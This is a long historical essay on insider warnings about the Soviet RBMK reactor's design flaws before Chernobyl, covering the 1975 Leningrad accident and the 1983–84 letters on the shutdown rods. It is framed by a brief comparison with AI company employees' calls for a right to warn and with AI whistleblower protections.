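# Insider warnings about the RBMK reactor and the right of AI employees to warn

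## The RBMK reactor, the bodies responsible for it, and what counts as a warning

The RBMK is a Soviet type of nuclear power reactor in which water-cooled fuel runs through a large stack of graphite. One of them, Unit 4 of the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. By then Soviet nuclear engineers had known for years about several of the properties that made the explosion possible. They had measured and documented them and in some cases proposed repairs, but the defects were still there in 1986. Some of these engineers worked at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the physics institute that supervised the science of the RBMK.

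In 2024 it emerged that exit agreements at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Current and former employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, then publicly asked for a "right to warn" about the risks of the technology. The dispute over insider warnings has since spread to dismissals at OpenAI in 2026 and to laws, some passed and some only proposed, that protect AI whistleblowers (insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it). People judging the Soviet warnings know what happened afterwards, but the outcome of the AI warnings is still unknown.

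### How an RBMK works

Soviet engineers designed the RBMK (the Russian initials for "high-power channel reactor") between 1964 and 1966. Seven were still operating in 2025, according to Energy Encyclopedia's *Reaktor Bolshoy Moshchnosti Kanalnyy, RBMK*. The World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* reports that no other power reactor combines graphite with water.

The main public source on the RBMK's design is *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The core is a graphite cylinder 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across. About 1,660 metal tubes run vertically through it, each containing uranium fuel. Water enters the tubes at the bottom and boils as it rises past the fuel, and the steam drives the turbines.

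When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three fast neutrons. Slow neutrons are far better at splitting the next nucleus, so the reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In most Western power reactors the cooling water is also the moderator, and if it boils away the chain reaction fades. In an RBMK the moderator is graphite. The water carries off heat, but it also absorbs some neutrons. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons while the graphite keeps slowing them, so the chain reaction can speed up.

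Engineers express this with a quantity called reactivity. If *k* is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another, reactivity is (*k* − 1)/*k*. Power holds steady when reactivity is zero and rises when it is positive. The void coefficient is the change in reactivity for each percentage point of the coolant's volume that turns to steam bubbles, or "voids". INSAG-7 gives a void coefficient of +2.0 to +2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for an RBMK in its normal refuelling routine.

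Whether that is a large number depends on the delayed neutron fraction, β. Nearly all the neutrons from a fission are prompt, meaning they appear at once. A small share, β, is released milliseconds to minutes later, as the fission fragments decay. As long as reactivity stays below β, the chain reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons, and their delay slows the rise in power enough for machinery and people to respond. At 1β the prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, and above it power can multiply many times within a second. The RBMK's emergency rods took 18 seconds to travel fully into the core.

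Suppose, then, that steam rises by 20 percentage points:

20 × (2.0 to 2.5) × 10⁻⁴ = 4.0 to 5.0 × 10⁻³

The middle of that range is 4.5 × 10⁻³. INSAG-7 does not give a value for β, but it also puts the effect of losing all the coolant at +4β to +5β, and its figures imply that β is about 0.005. A 20-point rise in steam therefore adds about 0.9β, which is nearly enough to reach the threshold, and losing all the coolant would take the reactor far past it.

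The sum leaves out every opposing effect. For instance, fuel absorbs more neutrons as it heats up, and near full power this outweighed the effect of the steam, so a small rise in power tended to correct itself. This was not the case at low power, where the same small increase produces far more steam by volume, as a defence of the Chernobyl operators in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, explains. The Soviet investigators whose report forms Annex I of INSAG-7 found no calculations or measurements of the void coefficient below half power, and the accident began at about 6 per cent of full power.

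The coefficient also changed as the reactor aged. A new core contained about 240 extra neutron absorbers, and with them in place, more steam meant less reactivity. Operators removed the absorbers as the fuel burned, because this got more energy out of the uranium. At the first RBMK, Leningrad Unit 1, engineers measured a void effect of −0.22β with 211 absorbers in place and +5.1β with 32. Chernobyl Unit 4 had one absorber left on the night it exploded. But the design documents gave the coefficient as negative in both the initial and the steady state, and the designers concluded that if a main pipe burst, the reactor would shut itself down once the water was gone.

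The operating reactivity margin, or ORM, also matters for the warnings. Operators keep some control rods partly inserted so that they can withdraw them when reactivity falls. The ORM measures this reserve in standard rods, so a margin of 15 means that withdrawing every rod completely would free as much reactivity as 15 standard rods can absorb. At Chernobyl the normal margin at full power was 26 to 30. Below 26 the staff needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and at 15 they had to shut down the reactor immediately.

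The staff thought this limit was meant to keep the power even across a very large core. Nobody had explained to them that having few rods inserted had two other effects. It made the void coefficient more strongly positive. It also meant that an emergency shutdown had to start with nearly all the rods at the top of their travel, and their first movement from there could briefly add reactivity. Engineers measured this "positive scram effect" in 1983. The computer that calculated the ORM was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each full cycle, and no alarm was tied to its result.

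### Who was responsible for what

A Soviet government decree of September 1966 divided the work between two ministries. The institutes and the regulator fitted in around them.

| Body | Part in the RBMK | Answered to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kurchatov Institute | Scientific Manager: reactor physics, scientific approval of the design | Ministry of Medium Machine Building |
| NIKIET, a design institute | Chief Design Engineer: the reactor and its control rods | Ministry of Medium Machine Building |
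| Ministry of Medium Machine Building | Nuclear weapons; reactor research, design and fuel | Council of Ministers |
| Ministry of Power | Building and running most of the nuclear power stations | Council of Ministers |
| State Committee for the Supervision of Nuclear Power Safety | Regulator: approving designs and any departure from the safety rules | Ministry of Medium Machine Building, until 1983 or 1984 |

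As the last column shows, a Kurchatov physicist who wrote to the designers at NIKIET about a fault was writing to another office of the same ministry. This ministry had designed the reactor, and for most of the reactor's history it also contained the regulator. Annex I of INSAG-7 gives slightly inconsistent dates for when the regulator became a separate body, but both are after May 1975, when it approved the safety report for Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4. The people who ran the stations mostly worked for the other ministry. Nikolai Shteynberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who led the inquiry printed as Annex I, told Nuclear Engineering International that Medium Machine Building's immunity from outside criticism had bred self-confidence "and even arrogance".

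Known defects should have been recorded in the plant's safety report. The nuclear safety rules of 1974 required the designers to list every departure from the rules there and to get the regulator's consent to each. The rules also called it "desirable" that a rise in power should never add reactivity, and required explicit proof of safety for any reactor in which it could. Shteynberg's commission found neither the list nor the proof for Chernobyl's second pair of reactors. Officially there were no violations, so nobody had to devise measures to compensate for the ones that existed.

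Correcting the design would also have meant reopening a choice the state had made for reasons of supply. When planners compared three reactor types for Chernobyl, the RBMK ranked worst on engineering and economic grounds, but its equipment was easier to get. Shteynberg adds that Soviet industry could not mass-produce the heavy steel vessels that the main rival design needed. In his view, economic concerns took priority over safety whenever the two conflicted. That is one participant's judgement, though it fits the planning history in Annex I.

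### The accident and the main sources

On 25 April 1986 the staff of Unit 4 began to shut the reactor down for maintenance. During the shutdown they planned to test whether a turbine still spinning after they cut off its steam could briefly power the cooling pumps. The grid controller in Kiev asked them to wait, and the reactor ran at about half power until after 11 p.m. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. At 00:28 on 26 April the power fell almost to zero, and the operators withdrew more rods to raise it. They steadied the reactor at 200 megawatts of heat, although the test plan called for at least 700. The ORM, as specialists later reconstructed it, was about 8 rods. The test started at 01:23:04. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button and the rods began to descend. Within about three seconds the instruments registered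 a runaway rise in power. Fuel broke up, tubes burst, and the steam lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover. The IAEA's advisers concluded in INSAG-7 that nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but that the descending rods probably made the decisive contribution.

That uncertainty is not very important to the history of the warnings. The advisers wrote that it made no difference whether the rods were the final step in causing the accident, because the defect existed and could have caused it. They also called it "reprehensible" that people had known of the defect for so long without removing it.

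INSAG-7 revises the same advisory group's first account of the accident, published in 1986, which relied on a Soviet delegation that blamed the operators. The revision shifts much of the blame to the reactor's design and withdraws several accusations against the staff, but still finds that they acted badly in important respects. The group reviewed later technical studies and relied on two Soviet reports from 1991 rather than investigating the accident on site. It printed the two reports as annexes, and they are very different kinds of evidence.

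The Shteynberg Commission, which the Soviet regulator set up in February 1990, wrote Annex I. The annex compares the design with the rules article by article and cites internal letters and reports by number and date, which makes it the best single source on who knew what. The IAEA warns that the Soviet documents cited are generally not available in English and that it cannot supply them, so most readers depend on the commission's choice of quotations. The commission's chairman came from the operating side, which had an interest in a verdict against the designers, but the commission also lists the operators' violations and faults all parties, including the regulators. Shteynberg told Nuclear Engineering International that NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute refused to hand over the recorded data from the plant. He said his team got it from the evidence in the criminal case, which the Supreme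 Court was storing in a separate room because the papers were radioactive.

The heads of those two institutes helped write Annex II. They had strong reasons to play the defects down, which makes their admissions more credible. They list the variable void coefficient and a shutdown system that was slow and could add reactivity as drawbacks of the RBMK. The two annexes largely agree on the physics, but Annex II contains almost nothing about who knew of these drawbacks before 1986, so Annex I is often the only source on that question.

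### Four kinds of warning

"Soviet scientists warned about the reactor" can describe several quite different acts. So can the equivalent sentence about AI researchers.

The most ordinary kind of warning is a technical memo inside an institution. An engineer finds a problem and reports it to colleagues or to the office that can fix it, usually as part of the job. Most of the warnings in Annex I are of this kind, including the Kurchatov Institute's letter of December 1983 about the control rods. A memo is strong evidence of what the institution knew, but it is not evidence that the writer defied anyone or that the reactor's operators ever heard of the warning.

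A complaint to higher authority bypasses those responsible and goes to a director, a minister or a company's board. The writer is saying that the normal route has failed, and the people bypassed may well resent it. A disclosure to an outside body goes to someone with no stake in the project, such as an independent regulator, a court or a legislature. The Soviet nuclear industry had hardly any such body before 1983. A public warning is open to everyone, through the press or an open letter. The 2024 request for a right to warn was public, though it mainly asked for the freedom to give warnings.

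Writers on these events often confuse the categories. Nuclear Engineering International describes Shteynberg's team as whistleblowers in the introduction to its interview. In 1990, four years after the explosion, the team contradicted its government's official account, which took some courage. But it was also a state commission, working under a written order from the agency that employed its members.

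A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. Whether a report qualifies depends on what it contains and who receives it. The same facts may be protected in a letter to a regulator but not in a newspaper. Many whistleblower laws cover only reports of a breach of the law. A report about the RBMK would have met that test because the reactor's design broke written safety rules, but an AI researcher who thinks a model is dangerous may have no broken rule to report.

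Contracts can forbid, or appear to forbid, warnings that the law allows. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids revealing confidential information, such as the results of an unpublished safety test. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticizing the company, even when the criticism rests entirely on public facts. A former employee bound only by an NDA could still call the company's published safety report inadequate, but under a non-disparagement agreement that remark could be a breach of contract.

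## The Leningrad accident of 1975 and the call for a faster shutdown system

The first RBMK, Unit 1 at Leningrad, was also a test bed. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) quotes a 1972 speech in which Anatoly Aleksandrov, the director of the Kurchatov Institute, told the builders that the country needed the unit running quickly so that engineers could check their physics calculations and correct the faults before they built many more. The unit began commercial operation on 1 November 1974 (World Nuclear Association, *Leningrad 1*). On 30 November 1975, an attempt to restart the reactor wrecked part of the core and released radioactivity over the surrounding region.

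### The night of 30 November

The investigators' findings are still unpublished, so Yusov and colleagues, who are historians, work mostly from memoirs. Their main witness is Vitaliy Abakumov, a reactor engineer on that night's shift, who began publishing his account in 2013. He criticizes one of his colleagues harshly, but other people confirm part of what he says.

The operators were taking one of the unit's two turbines out of service for repair. They had unloaded it and brought the reactor down to half power when the turbine operator disconnected the wrong generator, the one still carrying full load. That turbine's protection tripped, and the emergency protection then shut down the reactor.

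From that moment, xenon made it harder to return to full power. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays over some hours into xenon-135, a neutron absorber. In a running reactor, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. After a shutdown, the iodine keeps decaying but few neutrons are left to destroy the xenon, so it builds up, and for a day or two it can be almost impossible to return to full power. The shift could restart at once or accept a long outage, and the deputy shift supervisor ordered a restart. Abakumov attributes the decision to the station's habit of putting the production plan before the operating rules, and to the shift's wish to keep its bonus.

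The senior reactor control engineer, Mikhail Karrask, had to withdraw nearly all the manual control rods to overcome the xenon. Abakumov puts the ORM at less than 8 rods. On the second attempt Karrask got a chain reaction going, but only around fuel channel 13-33. Xenon still suppressed the reaction in the rest of the core.

A made-up example shows why this is dangerous. An RBMK produces 3,200 megawatts of heat at full power. Suppose it is producing 640 megawatts, which is only 20 per cent of full power and looks harmless. If all of that heat comes from one tenth of the core, that tenth is working at twice its normal full-power rate.

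Something like this happened around channel 13-33. As Karrask raised the power, the fuel there exceeded its limits and its metal cladding failed. According to Abakumov, Karrask had also adjusted the signals from the detectors beside the core so that the system guarding against lopsided power would not interfere. Three NIKIET specialists who took part in the investigation recalled the same manipulation, without naming anyone. When an alarm showed moisture in the graphite, Karrask shut the reactor down. Channel 13-33's tube had burst, and the staff later had to unload nearly a hundred leaking fuel assemblies.

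Nobody told the local population about the release. Estimates of its size range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies (roughly 5 to 56 petabecquerels). The accident is rated level 3 on the International Nuclear Event Scale, compared with level 7 for Chernobyl.

V. I. Borec (usually spelled Borets in English), a trainee from the unfinished Chernobyl station, remembered the night differently. He had operated reactors at Tomsk-7, a closed city in Siberia, and had stayed for a second shift at Leningrad out of interest. *Vzpomíná V.I.Borec* (Borec, 2005), a Czech translation of his recollections, describes a reactor that stopped responding to its operator's controls. When an operator stops withdrawing rods, the power normally levels off or keeps rising at a steady rate. That night, the rise got faster by itself. The operator inserted a group of manual rods and four automatic ones, with no effect,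 and the emergency protection tripped twice. Borec compared it to a car that keeps accelerating after the driver takes his foot off the pedal, and whose brakes don't work.

Yusov and colleagues object that Borec was an onlooker and did not see the accident. Borec also wrote about thirty years later, when the RBMK's dangers were widely known. His account is best read as evidence about the restart before the damage. His account and Abakumov's can both be true, since the shift could have broken the rules and the reactor could then have behaved in a way that surprised an experienced operator.

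### The declared cause and the resolution of May 1976

The official explanation was that a manufacturing defect had caused a fuel channel to fail. A defect could explain one burst tube, but it is much harder to see how it could have left nearly a hundred fuel assemblies leaking. Neither Abakumov nor Borec gives the official explanation.

The Shteynberg Commission, in Annex I of the IAEA report, called the official cause of the accident "not very convincing". It cited as evidence a resolution of 5–6 May 1976 that set up a commission of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building to refine the reactor's safety provisions. The ministry's specialists listed the unresolved problem of how to keep the fuel and channels from overheating if an accident interrupted the water supply, given that the steam would add reactivity. They wanted an emergency system fast enough to cancel this added reactivity after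 a pipe burst and take the core well below the point at which a chain reaction can sustain itself.

The resolution also records the Kurchatov Institute's position that the RBMK needed an additional emergency system with a faster response. This position in effect contradicted the safety report for Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4, which the institute had approved and according to which the reactor would shut itself down after a burst pipe.

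The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so 2.5 seconds after an emergency signal they had travelled only one metre into a core seven metres high. According to research done after 1986, with an ORM of about 15 the rods removed less than 1β of reactivity in the first six seconds, while losing all the water would add 4β to 5β.

NIKIET had chosen a gentle shutdown because an RBMK station supplied a large share of the power on its grid, and the designers did not want it to drop out suddenly. According to their documents, all the rods fell together only if the station lost all electrical power. In other emergencies the system lowered the power in a controlled way to levels at which the plant could keep running. The Shteynberg Commission complained that the designers had analysed an emergency system for its usefulness to the electricity supply, although its purpose was nuclear safety.

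In May 1976 the ministry's commission recommended that NIKIET, together with the Kurchatov Institute, study the institute's calculations, make further ones to test whether the emergency protection was adequate, and then draw up recommendations. It also wanted faster progress on calculations and experiments about a sudden rise in steam. NIKIET, whose design was in question, therefore received a leading part in judging the criticism. Fifteen years later the Shteynberg Commission reported that these recommendations had still not led to action.

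This is good evidence that the Kurchatov Institute saw the shutdown system as inadequate ten years before Chernobyl. It is weaker evidence about the Leningrad accident, because the parts of the resolution that the Shteynberg Commission reproduces concern burst pipes and do not mention channel 13-33. The commission inferred from the timing and the content that the ministry's specialists blamed the design "rather than personnel errors", but the NIKIET investigators remembered a personnel error. Shteynberg also had a personal connection to the event, since Borec lists him as a member of the same group of trainees at Leningrad that November.

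Borec's account suggests how what he saw in the control room may have led to the resolution. A few days after the accident, he met a well-informed man at a friend's home. The man wanted to hear everything Borec had seen, then asked who was to blame. Borec named the Kurchatov Institute and NIKIET. "You are probably right," the man answered. He turned out to be Alexander Kramerov, a deputy to the RBMK's scientific leadership at the Kurchatov Institute. Borec says that Kramerov went back over the calculations and wrote to Nikolai Dollezhal, the head of NIKIET, proposing ways to remove the reactor's defects. This is consistent with the institute's position the following May, but none of these accounts includes the letters themselves.

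### What changed in the RBMK and what did not

On 1 December 1975, the day after the accident, the Soviet Council of Ministers approved the technical design of Chernobyl's second pair of reactors. The Council had had the papers since September, so the timing is probably a coincidence. But nobody redid the reactor's technical design for the later units, and the changes that followed were additions to it.

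| Measure | Origin | Position before April 1986 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel with 2.0 per cent uranium-235 instead of 1.8 | Decision of 1976 | In use; the newer units had it from the start |
| Automatic control of separate zones of the core | Decision of 1976 | In use |
| 211 control rods instead of 179 | Design of the newer units | In use there, with the rods themselves unchanged |
| Minimum ORM of 15 rods | Changes after the Leningrad accident | In the operating rules |
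| Shortened rods to enter from below in an emergency | NIKIET proposal No. 264, 22 February 1977 | Absent from most units, including Chernobyl 4 |
| Additional fast shutdown system | Kurchatov Institute position, May 1976 | Absent everywhere |

As a core aged and its void effect approached +5β, the power could tilt from one side of the reactor to the other within about three minutes, and the staff struggled to keep it level. The first two measures, richer fuel and zone control, made this easier to manage but did not remove the cause. The IAEA report's Annex I records that even with 2 per cent fuel and a normal ORM, the void effect climbed back towards +5β as the fuel burned.

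Proposal No. 264 concerned a small set of shortened rods that entered the RBMK core from below. These rods evened out the power between top and bottom and did not respond to an emergency signal. NIKIET proposed that they should. The Shteynberg Commission says this was meant to offset the reactivity that the main rods could add as they came down. If so, NIKIET had some idea of the positive scram effect in 1977, six years before engineers measured it. But the commission does not quote the proposal, so it is hard to tell how well NIKIET understood the danger.

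In a 1980 study, NIKIET listed what made the reactor harder to control. Faster coolant flow worsened its dynamic behaviour. A lower ORM made every reactivity coefficient except the fuel temperature coefficient more positive. Burnup turned the overall coefficient from negative to positive. At low power, local peaks could exceed ten times the average, and a control rod near such a peak could be tens of times more effective than one further away.

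All four conditions were present at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, when eight coolant pumps were running instead of the usual six. The study's known use was in the safety analysis for a planned third stage of the Chernobyl station, and no ban on running at low power followed for the reactors already in operation. The Shteynberg Commission concluded from the study that the designers were "well aware" of the possible danger. Elsewhere in the same annex, the commission is more cautious and supposes that the designers never calculated the consequences and did not see that these could be disastrous. The second reading seems more likely, because the study listed bad tendencies but did not include a calculation showing that a reactor could explode.

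The fast shutdown system, with 24 extra rods able to remove more than 2β in under 2.5 seconds, came only after the Chernobyl accident.

### What operators at other stations heard

The Leningrad station belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, while the stations at Kursk and Chernobyl, which were about to start the same kind of reactor, belonged to the Ministry of Power. According to Yusov and colleagues, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building investigated the accident alone and did not let the Ministry of Power take part or even read the material. The IAEA's advisers concluded that Chernobyl's operating staff did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident.

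The next morning, Borec asked to read the shift supervisor's logbook and learned that the director had forbidden it. The deputy director for security then called him in to find out what he had seen that was not in the log. Borec told him that a reactor with such characteristics could explode, and the deputy director replied that a Soviet reactor could not be dangerous. A deputy chief engineer, V. P. Fuks, came in during the argument, listened, and promised to study the problem with the researchers.

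But Borec also says that when he returned to Chernobyl he told the station's management and his fellow reactor engineers about the accident and its causes. He says he described it again at a safety meeting in Moscow in September 1984, and that the minutes reached Chernobyl's managers. If he is right, the advisers' conclusion is too broad, at least for the managers. Still, the two accounts are fairly close. Unlike an official finding, an engineer's spoken report in 1975 could not change the operating rules, and someone who joined a Unit 4 shift in the 1980s might never have heard of it.

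None of the people who raised the problem seems to have suffered for it. Borec rose to deputy head of Chernobyl's commissioning and testing department, and Fuks later became director of another nuclear station. The reprimands went to the director and chief engineer at Leningrad, the heads of the design institutes, and Karrask's shift, which he thought deserved awards.

### Leningrad as a precursor to Chernobyl

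The IAEA's advisers say only that "some" consider the Leningrad accident a precursor to Chernobyl. Yusov and colleagues cite Russian specialists who call it a rehearsal, or a "micro-Chernobyl".

The Leningrad and Chernobyl accidents were very similar up to the last minute. On both nights something interrupted a planned reduction in power, xenon built up, and the operators withdrew nearly all the rods to keep the reactor going. Both times they went below the permitted ORM, and parts of the very large core began to behave like separate reactors. Borec says that at 7:45 on the morning of 25 April 1986, reminded of Leningrad, he asked the head of Chernobyl's physics laboratory to have the test stopped and the reactor shut down because the ORM was too low. More than ten years later he learned that the man in charge of the test had refused. Only Borec reports the conversation, but the plant's records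 show an ORM of 13.2 at 7:10 that morning, below the limit of 15.

The emergency shutdown worked at Leningrad, whereas at Chernobyl it probably set off the final surge. Only one channel burst at Leningrad, and the space around an RBMK core could cope with the steam from about two, but several burst together at Chernobyl. Karrask claimed that his shift had saved the country from a Chernobyl. Abakumov attributes the outcome to the reactor's physics instead, arguing that the rods in Unit 1 could not have set off a large enough steam effect at that time. This is plausible because the reactor was young and may still have held many of its original absorbers. The argument cannot be settled, however, because neither man says how many absorbers were in the core that night.

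The Leningrad accident was therefore only a limited precursor to Chernobyl. It showed what low ORM, xenon and local overheating could do together, but it gave no sign that the shutdown rods themselves might start a runaway. Yusov and colleagues list the 15-rod minimum, which also applied at Chernobyl, among the changes made after the accident. A note by Borec's translator puts the earlier limit at 10. The staff of Unit 4, who broke the 15-rod rule in April 1986, had not been told the history behind it.

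## The 1983 warning that shutdown rods could raise the reactor's power

The first measurements suggesting that the shutdown rods themselves could start a runaway came in November and December 1983, eight years after the Leningrad accident. Engineers starting up two new RBMKs, one of them Chernobyl Unit 4, found that reactivity rose slightly when control rods began to move into the core. By early February 1984, both the Kurchatov Institute and NIKIET had described the effect in letters and proposed remedies, but the most important ones had not been carried out when Unit 4 exploded.

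### How a shutdown rod could add reactivity

An RBMK control rod moved up and down in its own channel of cooling water. The upper part of the rod absorbed neutrons. A 4.5-metre length of graphite, called the displacer, hung below this absorber on a telescopic link. When the absorber was raised, the displacer kept most of the water out of the space beneath it. Water also absorbs neutrons, so without the displacer, raising the rod would have increased reactivity less.

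The graphite displacer was 2.5 metres shorter than the core. When an operator fully raised a rod, the absorber was above the core and the displacer sat in the middle of it, with 1.25 metres of water above the displacer and 1.25 metres below.

Suppose that someone then presses the emergency button. The rod starts down at 0.4 metres a second. At the top of the core the absorber enters and reactivity falls. At the bottom, the graphite moves into the lowest 1.25 metres and pushes out the water, which had been absorbing neutrons, so reactivity rises there. Clearing the water takes about three seconds:

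1.25 m ÷ 0.4 m/s ≈ 3.1 s

The full 18-second descent was so slow mainly because the water in the narrow channel resisted the rod.

Whether the reactor as a whole gains or loses reactivity in those first seconds depends on where the neutrons are. As an example with invented numbers, if both ends of the core matter equally, the absorber at the top might remove 3 units of reactivity while the loss of water at the bottom adds 1, for a net effect of −2. If most of the chain reaction is near the bottom, so that changes there count four times as much, the loss of water adds 4 and the net effect is +1. A high concentration of xenon in the middle of the core can produce a similar result, because the top and bottom then behave almost like separate reactors, and the absorbers slow the upper one while the graphite speeds up the lower one.

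Whether the shutdown rods raise the reactor's power also depends on how many start from the top. A rod that is already well inserted has its absorber where there are many neutrons, so it begins to reduce reactivity at once. According to post-accident research cited in Annex I of the IAEA report, an emergency shutdown with an ORM of about 30 strongly reduced reactivity, but with an ORM of 7 the rods added reactivity for the first eight seconds. The ORM in Unit 4 just before the explosion was about 8.

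### From seven-metre absorbers to five

The 1965 draft design had no such gap at the bottom. Its 212 rods had absorbers and displacers 7 metres long, the full height of the core, and 68 of them were for emergencies. The technical design that followed had 179 rods, most with 6-metre absorbers, and only 20 emergency rods. In the final version, all but 21 shortened rods had 5-metre absorbers. The later reactors, including Chernobyl 4, had more rods of the same kind, 24 of them for emergencies.

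The Shteynberg Commission traced these changes without explaining why the designers made them, but it did explain why a rod should cover the whole core. A horizontal slice of the core between 0.7 and 2 metres thick, depending on the reactor's condition, could sustain a chain reaction on its own. Rods that stopped short of the bottom could leave such a slice uncontrolled there, and the 1974 safety rules required an emergency system that prevented this.

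### The start-up tests of 1983

Before a new reactor generates electricity, engineers start a weak chain reaction and calibrate the control rods by moving them and measuring how reactivity changes. In late 1983 they did this at Chernobyl 4 and at Ignalina 1 in Soviet Lithuania, the first RBMK-1500, a more powerful model.

The fullest account of the results is a letter of 2 February 1984, which the history website Forgotten Chernobyl has published in English translation. The site attributes it to Ignalina's operators, but NIKIET almost certainly wrote it. The letterhead has only a post-box number, a common Soviet way of hiding a nuclear or military organisation, and the translator identifies the number as NIKIET's. Y. M. Cherkashov, whom the IAEA report lists as a NIKIET specialist, signed the letter, and Ignalina's director is on the mailing list. The date and main recommendation match those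 of the NIKIET letter cited by the Shteynberg Commission. The reference numbers differ slightly (050-0\1124 on the website, 050-01/1-120 in Annex I), perhaps because of a copying error.

A single manual control rod added up to 0.01β as it came down from the top. Four automatic rods together added 0.03β, and the 24 emergency rods together added the same amount. These figures are small compared with the 1β threshold, but Chernobyl 4 had about 175 rods that entered from above and carried displacers. Their total would be 1.75β if each added as much as the worst manual rod, or about 0.2β if each added only as much as the average emergency rod in the test. This scaling is crude, because the effect changes with the distribution of neutrons, but it shows that the measurements could not rule out a dangerous total.

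Calculations made after the accident put the rods' contribution on 26 April 1986 at about 1β, according to an article by Anatoly Dyatlov in Nuclear Engineering International. Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, drew up the programme for the fatal test and went to prison after the accident. He argued for the rest of his life that the designers were to blame.

NIKIET also mentioned slightly smaller effects in earlier calibrations at Chernobyl Units 3 and 4. Unit 3 was already in service in 1982, so somebody may have seen the effect before late 1983, when the Shteynberg Commission says tests first revealed it. Cherkashov called it a "known phenomenon".

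The commissions in charge of the start-ups took the warning seriously enough to propose changes. They wanted to limit raising manual rods all the way to the top, and to introduce a new rod with no column of water beneath it. They also suggested cooling the channels with a thin film of water instead of filling them, which would make the displacer unnecessary. Chernobyl 4 went into operation in December 1983 with the existing rods.

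### The Kurchatov Institute's letter

On 23 December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute set out its concerns in letter No. 33-08/67. The letter is known only through the Shteynberg Commission's quotations and summary, which name neither its author nor its addressee. The Russian reference list in Annex I marks it "for official use", a restricted category.

The institute described a situation that could arise at any RBMK station. One of the two turbines stops and the reactor goes down to half power. Xenon builds up, so the ORM falls. Power also becomes more unevenly distributed over the height of the core, until the most active level produces about 1.9 times the average, compared with a design figure of 1.4 for Chernobyl 4. If the emergency system then operates, it may add reactivity. The institute thought a more thorough analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations".

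Losing a turbine is an ordinary event at a power station, and the Leningrad accident had begun that way. For part of 25 April 1986, Unit 4 was also at half power with one turbine disconnected and xenon in the core. The letter identified the mechanism of the explosion and xenon's role in creating the conditions for it, but did not predict it exactly. The explosion came later, at much lower power and with far fewer rods inserted.

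The Kurchatov Institute made three proposals:

- The designers should change the manual and emergency rods so that no water remained under the displacer of a raised rod.
- Specialists should carefully analyse how the reactor behaved in accidents and during changes of power, using the measured characteristics of the rods.
- Until this was done, the operating regulations should limit the number of rods that operators could withdraw completely.

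The Shteynberg Commission thought these measures might have prevented the Chernobyl accident. New rods would have taken time to design and make, but the temporary limit needed only a change in the rules.

### NIKIET's letter of February 1984

NIKIET issued its letter six weeks later. Cherkashov addressed it to E. V. Kulikov, the head of another organisation with a post-box number, and the space for the number of the letter being answered is blank, so it was not formally a reply. Copies went to the Kurchatov Institute and to the directors of the Kursk, Chernobyl, Smolensk and Ignalina stations.

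Cherkashov was much less worried than the Kurchatov Institute. He stressed that the rise occurred only when rods started from their highest position and the neutrons were concentrated low in the core. Engineers had never seen it when they dropped all the rods together. He explained that in normal operation up to a few dozen rods were partly inserted, and that their effect hid the rise caused by the others.

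This described the tests reasonably well but was a poor basis for confidence in an emergency. To counteract xenon, operators withdrew the rods that hid the effect. Cherkashov's condition about the neutrons was also too narrow. Just before the 1986 explosion, the power in Unit 4 peaked near both the top and the bottom of the core, and the upper peak was larger.

NIKIET nevertheless proposed a limit like the one the Kurchatov Institute wanted. Operators of an RBMK-1000, the model at Chernobyl, were to withdraw no more than 150 rods completely and keep the others at least 0.5 metres inside the core. For the RBMK-1500, the limit was 130 rods. Cherkashov also recommended studying a longer link between absorber and displacer, which would move the water out of the core. He suggested reconsidering film-cooled channels too. The designers had dropped earlier plans for these channels because they had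 not tested them enough. His "radical solution" was to make the core only 6 metres high, which he expected would also save uranium.

The Shteynberg Commission objected that the 150-rod limit was far too weak, because it still allowed an ORM of 3 to 5 rods. The commission did not show its working, but a rough check gives a similar result. Chernobyl 4 had 211 rods, so 61 would have remained partly inserted. If depth counts in simple proportion, half a metre of each in a 7-metre core comes to:

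61 × 0.5 ÷ 7 ≈ 4.4 rods

The existing minimum was 15. A rod lowered by half a metre still had about 0.75 metres of water under its graphite, so it could add some reactivity at the bottom.

The criticism is slightly unfair, because NIKIET's limit would have applied alongside the 15-rod minimum, and the two together would have been stricter than either alone. Elsewhere in Annex I, the commission accepts that the rise would have been smaller if fewer rods had been fully raised.

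Engineers had already put one remedy into practice. Some automatic control rods had a short link and 2.5 metres of water below the displacer, and Cherkashov reported that engineers had cut the displacers off these rods at all operating units. The designers were therefore able to alter rods in working reactors, but they left the displacers on the manual and emergency rods, which were much more numerous.

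V. P. Brukhanov, the director of the Chernobyl station, was on the letter's mailing list. If the letter reached him, he would have learned that rods moving down from the top could add reactivity and that NIKIET wanted a limit. But he would not have learned from it that the shutdown system could destroy the reactor, because Cherkashov described no dangerous scenario or possible damage. Dyatlov, who worked under Brukhanov, maintained that the RBMK documentation contained no warning that emergency protection could drive the reactor out of control at a low ORM. Dyatlov had an interest in saying so, but the Shteynberg Commission also found that the operating staff did not know about this danger.

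### What happened to the proposals

The 150-rod limit never entered the operating rules, and the IAEA's advisers concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten". The edition of the rules in force at Units 3 and 4 on the night of the accident dated from 1984, the same year as NIKIET's letter. Annex I does not establish who should have added the limit. Its reference list attributes the Chernobyl rules to a production group called Soyuzatomenergo and the standard RBMK procedures of 1982 to the Kurchatov Institute, so the institute that asked for the limit had some part in writing the rules that omitted it.

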